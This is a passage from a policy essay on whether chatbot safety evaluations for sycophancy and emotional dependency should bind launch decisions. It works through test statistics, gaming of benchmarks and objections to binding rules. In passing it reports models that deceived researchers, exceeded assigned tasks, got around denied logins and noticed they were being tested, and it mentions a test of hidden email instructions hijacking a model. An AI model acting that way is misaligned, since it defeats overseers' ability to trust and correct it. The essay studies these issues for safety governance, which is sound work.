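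For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI expected replies that broke its mental health policy to fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of the total, and replies with forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It concluded that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk, because the rate was still low. OpenAI was reasoning about expected harm, but without a published limit. If a billion people each received ten replies a week, an increase of two in every 10,000 would mean two million more replies with forbidden sexual content each week.

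The hardest number to estimate is the harm from an average bad reply. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot has to encourage a lonely person before they become dependent, or how often one more such reply makes no difference. This uncertainty matters a great deal if a company wants to state a maximum acceptable harm, but it matters less when the company compares two versions of the same product, because the number of users and the harm per reply are roughly the same for both.

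A limit on total harm also treats small companies leniently. A start-up with 5,000 users could launch a chatbot that badly harmed one in ten of them and still cause less total harm than a slightly flawed ChatGPT. A floor would protect those 5,000 people better, which is one reason to use both.

### How much of a drop is chance

OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations behind each GPT-5.1 score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the Instant model got worse or its score changed by chance.

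A standard way to check is to divide the drop by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. If p is the average of the two scores and n is the number of conversations each version answered, the result is

z = (0.986 − 0.945) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the versions were equally good, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time. With 100 independent conversations, the drop in emotional reliance gives a z of about 1.6, which could easily be due to chance. With 500, z is about 3.6, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

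The decimals in the scores suggest how many conversations the test used. A set of 100 can't produce a score of 0.986 if each conversation either passes or fails. The smallest set that can produce all three Instant scores for emotional reliance (0.688, 0.986 and 0.945) has 218 conversations. At that size, the drop from 0.986 to 0.945 has a z of about 2.4, so it was probably real. This inference would fail if OpenAI averaged several runs, or if many of the conversations were near copies and so provided less evidence than their number suggests.

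It would take about 1,700 conversations to distinguish the Thinking model's smaller drop on emotional reliance from chance, whereas about 40 would be enough to confirm its gain on mental health. But in OpenAI's A/B test with real users, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. Perhaps the model got worse in extreme conversations and better in ordinary ones, or perhaps the drop in its test score was noise. Either way, a rule based only on that score would have blocked a model that was probably an improvement for most of its users.

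For the Instant model, the A/B test also suggested a decline in emotional reliance, but with low confidence. OpenAI would need about 110,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% in the share of users showing heightened attachment. That assumes the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

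A trial of 220,000 people would involve only about one in 4,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users. If the new version did raise the rate to 0.20%, the trial would leave about 55 more people attached than the old version would have, while a launch to a billion people would leave 500,000 more. A company of OpenAI's size has enough users for a trial this large, so running a smaller A/B test is a choice. A start-up may not have 220,000 users, in which case it would have to rely on its test prompts.

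### False blocks and false passes

Any threshold will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, either blocking a version that is no worse than the old one (a false block) or passing one that is worse (a false pass).

When a test wrongly blocks a launch, the company loses time and revenue, and users wait longer for the new version's improvements. A minimum score of 0.90 on OpenAI's test for hateful content would have wrongly blocked GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for its predecessor, but OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

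A false pass mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as a teenager who stops confiding in anyone but the chatbot, and the parents who can't work out why. The company may eventually face lawsuits or bad publicity, but often it won't.

A stricter threshold lets through fewer unsafe versions but blocks more safe ones. Suppose a company launches a version only if it scores at least as well as the last one in all 13 categories on the GPT-5.1 card. Even if the two versions are equally good, the new one has about an even chance of scoring lower in any given category. If the category scores vary independently, it would pass all 13 only about once in 8,000 attempts. A no-regression rule that ignores chance would therefore block almost every launch.

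The usual remedy is to count only drops that are statistically significant. For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI used a test with up to about a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an unchanged category of reply as worse, and didn't correct for checking several categories at once. With 13 independent categories, none of which had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 49%. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a day's investigation, but if an alarm automatically stops a launch, it could often stop one needlessly.

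A worse flaw of counting only significant drops is that a company could make blocked launches less likely by running fewer test conversations. If GPT-5.1 Instant's true failure rate on emotional reliance had risen from 1.4% to 5.5%, a test with 100 conversations would have had only about a 35% chance of producing a significant result, compared with about 95% for a test with 500.

At least twice, OpenAI has launched a model that did worse than its predecessor on test prompts but not in an A/B test with real users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the model did worse on self-harm in two different tests, but the company saw no increase in bad replies on self-harm among real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update to ChatGPT that August, reports a larger drop. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.967 to 0.901,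 which means its failure rate tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant, again saw no increase among real users, and launched the model. Both decisions may have been right, but a small A/B test will usually find no increase in a rare problem even if there is one. The results are therefore reassuring only if the A/B tests were large enough to detect the increase the company feared, and OpenAI did not publish the size of either one.

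Drug researchers use a better rule for this situation, the non-inferiority test. The company decides how large a drop it could tolerate, say two percentage points, and launches only if the evidence rules out a larger one. With 500 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1 Instant's change on emotional reliance runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a fall of 1.9. With 100, it runs from a fall of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.9. Both intervals include falls of more than two points, so the model fails in both cases, and running a smaller test no longer helps the company. A version exactly as good as October's would need about 540 conversations to have an 80% chance of passing, which is easy to run when software plays the user and grades the replies.

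How cautious to be depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the new version is worse, H the harm of launching it if it is, and D the cost of delaying it if it isn't. Blocking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, or in other words when

p > D ÷ (D + H)

If a harmful launch is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the company should block the launch whenever it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the version is worse. A company that blocks only when it is 95% sure is treating a needless delay as 19 times as bad as a harmful launch. Few people would defend that ratio for a test about psychosis or self-harm, though some might defend it for a test about excessive compliments.

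The delay in the GPT-5.1 case might have been short. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.938 on emotional reliance and 0.995 on mental health, and that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.955 and 0.915. All four scores are above 0.90, so if OpenAI had applied that floor in November, its customers would probably have waited about a month for a model that met it. The wait might have been longer if repairing a blocked GPT-5.1 had delayed GPT-5.2, or shorter if engineers had fixed GPT-5.1 first.

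A strict no-regression rule would have caused more trouble, because GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.7 points lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on emotional reliance. Confirming a difference that small would take about 8,600 conversations.

### When the test changes

The emotional reliance test has changed several times since OpenAI introduced it. For each new model, the table gives the score of the model it replaced or updated, followed by the new model's score.

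| Date | Earlier model | New model | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.976 | First version |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 | August model now scores 0.688 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.938 | None apparent |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.952 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.992 | Simulated users, every message graded |
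| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 | GPT-5.3 Instant now scores 0.987 |

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 Instant a score of 0.507 and noted that the new tests might change. Sixteen days later, on the GPT-5.1 card, the same version scored 0.688. The label refers to a dated version of the model, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grader. The 18-point shift was more than four times the drop then measured in GPT-5.1 Instant. With a minimum score of 0.60, the August model would have failed in October and passed in November.

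In March 2026 OpenAI switched from testing with fixed conversations to testing with simulated users. The old and new tests aren't interchangeable, even though GPT-5.1 Instant happened to score 0.945 on both. GPT-5.2 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on the old test and slightly better on the new one, and GPT-5.1 Instant's mental health score fell from 0.883 to 0.832 with the switch.

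GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score in simulated conversations moved even more, from 0.911 in March to 0.816 in August. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, so it may have altered the model, the test or both. The company now rightly warns readers not to compare scores across cards, so outsiders can't use a year of cards to identify a trend.

Engineers can largely solve this problem by rerunning the old model whenever the test changes, which OpenAI usually does. A no-regression rule then still works, because both models get the same prompts and grader. A fixed floor is harder to maintain, because a floor of 0.90 becomes stricter if the prompts get harder, even if nobody intended that. The company would have to reset the floor each time the test changes, ideally by running a few old models on both versions and finding the new score that represents the same quality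 as the old floor.

A company that compares each model only with the one before it can miss small declines that add up. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower on emotional reliance than its predecessor, and GPT-5.2 Instant dropped a little further, so December's model scored nearly five points below October's. OpenAI nevertheless said the GPT-5.2 models had especially improved on emotional reliance, which was true of Thinking but not of Instant. A company can prevent this by also comparing each new model with the best recent one. It should rerun the older model on fresh prompts, because a record score is usually partly luck.

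In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in simulated conversations. But the August version of Sol had scored lower than June's GPT-5.5 Instant on all three, although only the self-harm drop was statistically significant. Astra could therefore score higher than Sol and still be worse than the model ChatGPT users had in June.

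The August result for emotional reliance also suggests that the test is still fairly small. Sol's failures rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, about as steep a rise as GPT-5.1 Instant's, yet OpenAI treated the two models as comparable. By the calculation above, a change of that size would be statistically insignificant only if the test provided fewer than about 240 independent observations per model. The test may still include thousands of messages, because messages from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together and so aren't independent. By contrast, for an evaluation published in August, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental health crises, an average of about 650 for each of the 77 model variants it tested.

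OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published in October 2026, lists a new measure, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulated conversations. OpenAI developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Because it is public, outsiders can run it on any company's model and compare the results directly, but developers can also train on it.

A threshold has to specify which version of the system engineers test, as well as which prompts they use. OpenAI ran its main tests of Astra on the bare model, without the filters and other protections it has in ChatGPT, but left the protections for teenagers on when it tested replies to users under 18. Both choices make sense, because testing the bare model shows what happens if a filter fails, and the full product is closer to what a teenager would use. But if a company could switch between the two versions after a bad result, it could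 easily pass.

### Training to the test

Once a score can stop a launch, engineers have a reason to raise the score itself. Suppose a model fails an emotional reliance test because it tells lonely users that it will always be there for them. The engineers collect the failed conversations, write better replies and train the model on them. The model learns to add "I hope you have friends you can talk to as well" whenever someone mentions loneliness, and its score rises from 0.88 to 0.97. But it still tells a student who doesn't mention loneliness to consult it before every decision. The engineers were right to fix known failures, but the higher score overstates how much safer the model has become.

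OpenAI tests whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack a model that reads it. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.575 on this test, and a month later GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.997. OpenAI explained that the test conversations came from the same data it had used for training, so the test doesn't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

A model can also raise its score through a feature the grader happens to reward. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 out of 100 with replies averaging 4,222 characters, against 63.1 for GPT-5 with 2,904. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 dropped to 50.9 and GPT-5 to 57.7, reversing their order. A dependency test could have the same weakness if the grader passes any reply that mentions friends or a therapist,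 even if the rest is clingy.

Companies can game a threshold without any training. A candidate model whose true score is 0.89, just below a floor of 0.90, has a bit more than a one in three chance of passing a test of 200 conversations by luck. If the company makes five candidates of the same quality and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. OpenAI built many candidates for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so this is a realistic risk even when nobody intends it.

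Reviewing only the failures has a similar effect. When GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.941 on a test that combined images with requests about self-harm, OpenAI's staff read the failed replies, found that the grader had wrongly failed some, and concluded that the model met its "safety launch requirements". The correction may have been sound, but corrections found by rereading only failures can only raise the score. Reviewers should also reread a random sample of the passes, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

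The best-known remedy is a hidden test set, which the people training the model never see. OpenAI already does this in other areas. For Astra, half of the prompts in one set of tests for resistance to manipulation came from an automated attacker that had supplied none of the training data. The company also wrote some of its alignment tests after it finished training the model. In one of these, Astra tried to get around a barrier, such as a denied login, in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is more convincing than a similar gain on a familiar test because the engineers could not have trained Astra on a test that did not yet exist.

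A hidden test set becomes less useful with use, because each time engineers find out that a candidate failed, they learn something about the prompts, even if they never read them. A company should therefore run the hidden test on each finished model only once, or a small fixed number of times, and count every attempt. It should also replace some of the prompts regularly, for example a quarter of them every few months, and keep the rest so that results can be compared over time. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on new ones of equal difficulty, the engineers have probably tuned it to the old ones.

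Transluce's results suggest that new prompts should cover less obvious signs of risk. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. Those cases may simply be harder, but we would expect the same pattern if developers had concentrated on the situations that most tests include.

Hidden prompts won't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI checks for this by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about how it will be graded or monitored. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading as a result, so a steady score could hide a decline. He is writing about tests of whether models obey their developers, and nobody has shown that a chatbot treats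 a simulated lonely user differently from a real one. But simulated users are often more extreme than real ones, which could give them away. Tests that rewrite replies in real conversations are probably harder for a model to recognise, and measurements after launch are harder still.

Engineers can't train a model to satisfy a complaint that nobody has made yet, which is another reason to let testers' objections delay a launch. Clinicians who read a random sample of the model's conversations could also delay it if they find a kind of harm that no test covers. Some of these delays will be unwarranted, because people can dislike a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A time limit would keep them short. For instance, the company could give its staff a week to test the complaint, and then apply the same margin as in its other tests.

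## The case for binding evaluations and the objections

A carefully chosen threshold achieves little if executives can launch a model that misses it. The case for taking that choice away from them has four premises:

1. Sycophancy and dependency do serious harm, and developers can foresee it.
2. Tests before launch detect harmful versions better than chance.
3. Managers who are free to weigh test results will tend to favour growth.
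4. A rule fixed in advance corrects this tendency at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, a failed test should stop the launch. OpenAI accepted something close to this conclusion in May 2025, when it wrote that personality and other behaviour problems "should be launch blocking". It has since launched models that did worse on such tests, so it evidently allows exceptions.

### Premise 1: serious and foreseeable harm

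The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make the strongest claims about harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports the states' allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates people into depending on the product. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes the death by suicide of Austin Gordon, 40, who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

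Developers had early warning of the danger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI staff discussed how a misaligned model might manipulate people.

The main objection is that serious problems can arise only for what Altman described as "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". In OpenAI's sample from autumn 2025, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, and no court has yet tested the allegations in the lawsuits.

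But a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That would be 40 to 120 million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, though most people who are prone to delusions will never have a crisis. A company also has good reason to hold back a version that validates delusions more often than the last one did, even without proof that its chatbot caused a particular death.

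The premise is weaker for everyday flattery. Someone told that their mediocre poem is wonderful usually loses very little. A rule that blocks a launch over replies to suicidal users is therefore easier to justify than one that blocks it over flattery.

### Premise 2: tests that beat chance

"Our evals won't catch everything," OpenAI wrote after HH, which had done well on the company's offline tests. Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. Still, tests can find specific weaknesses. When the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI simulated mental health crises, GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor but responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

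However, a test must do more than beat chance to justify blocking a launch. Suppose that one in ten updates is harmful, and that a test fails 70% of the harmful ones but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, it would fail seven harmful ones and 18 harmless ones. An update that fails therefore has a 28% chance of being harmful.

Whether a failed test justifies blocking a launch depends on how much worse a harmful launch would be than a needless delay. If it would be ten times as bad, the 9% cutoff calculated earlier applies, and the company should block the launch even though the test is mediocre and nearly three-quarters of the blocks would be mistakes. If it would be only twice as bad, as may be true of excessive praise, the cutoff is 33%, and the company should investigate further instead.

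Another danger is that staff will treat a pass as permission to launch. In this example 75 updates pass, and three of them are harmful. A company with a binding test might have dismissed the complaints about HH even faster because the model had met the official standard. Companies should therefore stop any launch that fails the test, and always require more than a pass before approving one.

### Premise 3: managers who favour growth

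In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all OpenAI employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

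OpenAI was under financial and competitive pressure. It was making no profit and had taken on more than $1 trillion in financial obligations to its suppliers, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that December. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* reported that Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. OpenAI's CEO declared the "code red" in December, and a leaked memo reported by Gizmodo outlined plans for a faster, more reliable and more personalised chatbot.

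OpenAI was already interested in usage figures in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction.

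Managers can meet a target for daily users without making a chatbot manipulative, for example by offering faster answers or better recipes. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Two months before the Code Orange, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." But a man who returns every day because he has stopped calling his friends adds as much to the daily user count as a cook who returns for the recipes.

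OpenAI's next move fits the premise. In November, within about a month of the head of ChatGPT complaining that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people, the company launched GPT-5.1, which was more personable but scored slightly worse on emotional reliance. When OpenAI (2026) later announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it wrote that feedback from customers who preferred that model's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

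That sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that executives traded safety for growth. Engineers had probably begun work on GPT-5.1 before the memo. None of the employees who described the memo reported an instruction to accept worse safety results. Warmth could also have lowered the score without anyone intending it.

Two former OpenAI employees make a broader complaint. Miles Brundage, once its head of policy research, argued that the company tends to release a model unless there is indisputable evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

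The best counterexample comes from the week before Robinson's essay. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model would probably have been a major improvement at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

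OpenAI's managers therefore don't always put growth first, but in this case they also had commercial reasons for caution. Few customers want a model that lies to them and opens their apps without permission, and after the Hugging Face breach another runaway agent could have badly damaged the company. But a flattering model can improve ratings and bring people back, so managers might still launch a flattering companion.

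It is also unclear how much discretion OpenAI exercised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet its high safety standards, according to 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The cancellation shows a binding test working well if OpenAI had fixed those standards in advance, but it shows good judgement without a binding test if executives decided after they saw the results.

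OpenAI is one company under unusual pressure, so its conduct can't establish a general claim about managers. Meta's leaders also rejected a protection that safety staff wanted, but Meta, like OpenAI, depends on holding people's attention. In late 2025, Anthropic was gaining business customers as what Search Engine Land called the "safer, more predictable" provider. A company with that reputation could lose sales by releasing a manipulative chatbot.

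The evidence supports a narrower premise, that managers tend to give a bad result too little weight when the behaviour behind it also helps them meet their targets. Dependency is one such behaviour, so the premise is enough to support binding rules for dependency tests, though not for every test a company runs.

### Premise 4: a rule fixed in advance

People who write a rule before the test results exist don't know which product it will delay, so they can weigh the harm to users more fairly than an executive can a week before a launch. They also know less about the product, which is why some people prefer to leave the decision to managers.

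OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, is an example of a company being too cautious about an unfamiliar product. It initially held the model back in 2019 because it feared malicious uses. In a later statement of its philosophy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company associated that decision with "a level of caution disproportionate to" the systems' apparent power. After HH it admitted that it had misread its users' feedback, but it called interpreting that feedback correctly "ultimately our responsibility". On this view, a company that has judged badly should improve its judgement.

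Robinson wants firmer controls but doubts that rules alone can provide them. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human errors, and he thinks OpenAI's underlying problem is its culture. His doubt is reasonable, because staff who see a rule as an obstacle can satisfy it by choosing an easier test. But culture is hard to change on a schedule, and a rule can at least give a cautious employee something to cite.

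There are five more specific objections to premise 4.

#### The existing model may be worse

Blocking a flawed update leaves people using the previous model, which may be worse. A minimum score of 0.90 on OpenAI's difficult mental health conversations would have blocked GPT-5 in August 2025, since the launch version later scored 0.251. Yet OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model it replaced.

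Blocking the August launch of GPT-5 could have done more harm than allowing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4o gave 1,000 poor replies a day, the August version of GPT-5 gave 750, and the improved version that followed about 60 days later gave 200. Launching in August produces 45,000 poor replies over those 60 days, while keeping GPT-4o until the improved version is ready produces 60,000. Blocking does less harm only if it leads engineers to finish within about 41 days, because 41 days at 1,000 replies and 19 days at 200 also add up to roughly 45,000. A block might well speed them up that much, but nobody could count on it.

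A rule that a new model must do no worse on the tests than the model in use avoids most of this problem. Mixed results like those of GPT-5.1 Thinking are harder, because somebody has to decide which change matters more. An urgent repair raises the same difficulty. This objection therefore defeats a rule without exceptions, and a sensible rule needs a waiver.

A rule that covers only launches does not apply to models already in use. It would not have stopped OpenAI from going back to GG, which had a known fault, when it withdrew HH. The company should run the same tests on its existing model and, if that model fails, set a deadline for repairing or replacing it.

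#### Companies may stop looking

On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy, child safety and user retention, among other subjects. Four days earlier, OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that staff should record as few bad results as possible.

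A binding rule adds to the temptation, because a bad result would delay a product as well as help a plaintiff. If a product has a one in five chance of failing a test, and failure would cost the company $50 million in delays, running the test has an expected cost of $10 million. The company could avoid that cost by choosing easier prompts, asking testers for their opinions in person instead of in writing, or not studying the problem. OpenAI might have been less willing to run its trial with MIT if the findings could have blocked its next model.

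The simplest answer is to treat a missing result as a failure, so that a company gains nothing by skipping a required test. This doesn't protect research into harms that the required tests don't yet cover, so a company could also let researchers run each new test for, say, six months before its results can block a launch. Researchers would have time to find out whether the test works, and managers would have less reason to fear it.

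Not testing is legally risky too. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI in their complaints of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing, so having no test results may look as bad in court as having poor ones. Liability rules could strengthen either the incentive to test or the incentive to avoid testing. The objection is serious, but it concerns how to write a binding rule, not whether to have one.

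#### Some harms appear only in real use

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that for subtle or emerging problems "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most". In this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches what happens and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. This can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, because those tests tend to be short. OpenAI found that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, so ChatGPT might mention a suicide hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later.

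HH can even be used to argue for quick correction, since OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, faster than any committee would have designed and run a new sycophancy test.

Users noticed the flattery in HH immediately because it was absurd, but a person who is slowly becoming dependent may be delighted with the chatbot for months. Human reviewers can't be relied on to notice either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages among millions of chats. Rolling back the model also doesn't restore a friendship that someone has let lapse.

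Robinson objects to trial and error itself, which he wrote "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", in a passage in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thinks the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He was writing largely about autonomous agents, but the point also applies to companions. The number of people who get a flawed version in its first week has grown with ChatGPT's popularity.

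Releasing an update in stages would reduce that number. If a launch to a billion people would leave 500,000 more of them attached, as in the earlier example, a month-long release to 1% of them would leave about 5,000.

The company must still decide what would stop the release from expanding. If managers judge each stage by ratings and usage, as they judged the trial of HH, staged release could spread a flattering model more slowly without stopping it. Harms that appear late are therefore a good reason to add blocking rules after launch while keeping the ones that apply before it.

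#### Adults may want a warm companion

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, thousands of people protested. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users were angry about losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Another compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Lai argues that removing the choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, but the figures show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together.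 The posts came from just 381 accounts, so they can't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 6,691 posts as arguments about users' rights or the legitimacy of the company's decisions. Together with appeals to public values and ethics, these made up a third of the reasons people gave for keeping the model.

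OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is hundreds of thousands of people. The figure may also understate the model's appeal, since OpenAI had brought it back for paying customers. In the same announcement, the company endorsed "treating adults like adults" and promised more choice "within appropriate safeguards".

One reply is that the protests were themselves a symptom of an unsafe attachment to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. This may be true of some protesters, but it is a dangerous argument for a company to rely on. The company could use it to dismiss any customer who disagrees, including a novelist who may be right that GPT-4o was better for her work.

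A more convincing argument is that people who choose a friendly chatbot have agreed to its tone, but not to having it confirm their delusions or discourage them from seeing friends. They may have no way of knowing that it does these things. The allegations about Gordon's death suggest that being an adult doesn't make someone safe. But if a dependency test fails replies merely for being affectionate, the protesters have a fair complaint, and the company should change the test.

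Autonomy is also a weaker objection to blocking a launch than to withdrawing a model. Nobody is attached to a version that has never been released, and people who receive an update by default did not choose it. If OpenAI had held back the most flattering versions of GPT-4o in spring 2025, fewer people might have lost a companion that August.

The objection to a strict rule holds only when an informed adult deliberately chooses an optional AI companion and can easily stop using it. In that case, the company could publish the poor score and warn the customer, and block only replies that almost nobody would knowingly choose.

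#### Customers may leave

A company that holds back a popular version may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Code Orange shows that OpenAI's managers took this danger seriously. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, also reported that people were making their own replacements before GPT-4o's retirement, and these may have fewer protections than ChatGPT.

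The evidence that safety drives customers away is weak. Gemini gained 200 million monthly users in the months when OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating, but Search Engine Land attributes some of that growth to a popular image generator.

Blocking the update would do users more harm than good only if many of them left. Suppose the current chatbot does one unit of harm per user, the flattering update would do two, and a competitor's chatbot does three. Launching the update to 100 users would do 200 units of harm. If the company blocks it and ten users switch to the competitor, the total is 120 units, with 90 from the users who stay and 30 from those who leave. Blocking the update would do more harm than launching it only if more than half of the users switched.

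The loss to the company is a stronger objection than the harm to its users. A business with OpenAI's obligations can't ignore even a small fall in revenue, and its managers may reasonably refuse a rule that their competitors don't follow. This helps explain why a company might not bind itself, and it is a reason to apply the same rule to every company. It doesn't show that the rule would be bad for chatbot users.

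### Rules between discretion and a strict ban

Two of the five objections rule out a requirement to block every product that fails its tests. Such a requirement would sometimes keep a worse model in use, and it would override adults who knowingly choose an optional product. The other three objections concern the risk that companies will avoid testing, harms that appear only in real use, and competition. They affect how a binding rule should work and whom it should cover.

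Several intermediate rules would leave managers some discretion.

| Rule | What it handles well | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Harms that appear only in real use | Slow harms, and stages that managers judge by popularity |
| Written reasons for launching after a failure | Worse existing models and faulty tests | Reasons that managers could give for any launch |
| Stricter rules for minors | Users least able to consent to the risk | Minors whom the company mistakes for adults |

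In a staged release, a company could give a new version to a randomly chosen 0.1% of its users for two weeks and to 1% for the next six, and expand further only if signs of attachment stayed within a limit it had set beforehand. OpenAI has proposed a related "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model early and comment on it. These users have at least agreed to take part, but they are likely to be more enthusiastic about chatbots than most users, and their approval could be as misleading as the ratings for HH. An alpha phase should come before the random stages, not replace them.

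Requiring a company to write down its reasons for launching despite a failed test works only if it limits which reasons are acceptable. The list could come from the objections: the existing model is worse overall, the test was faulty, or an urgent repair can't wait. It should exclude higher ratings and more frequent use, since a flattering model tends to have both. OpenAI could not have justified launching HH under this rule.

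Managers should also write down what they expect to happen after launch, for instance that the rate of poor replies to real users won't rise, and check the prediction a month later. If their predictions are often wrong, or if they launch after nine out of ten failed tests, the company should take the decision away from them.

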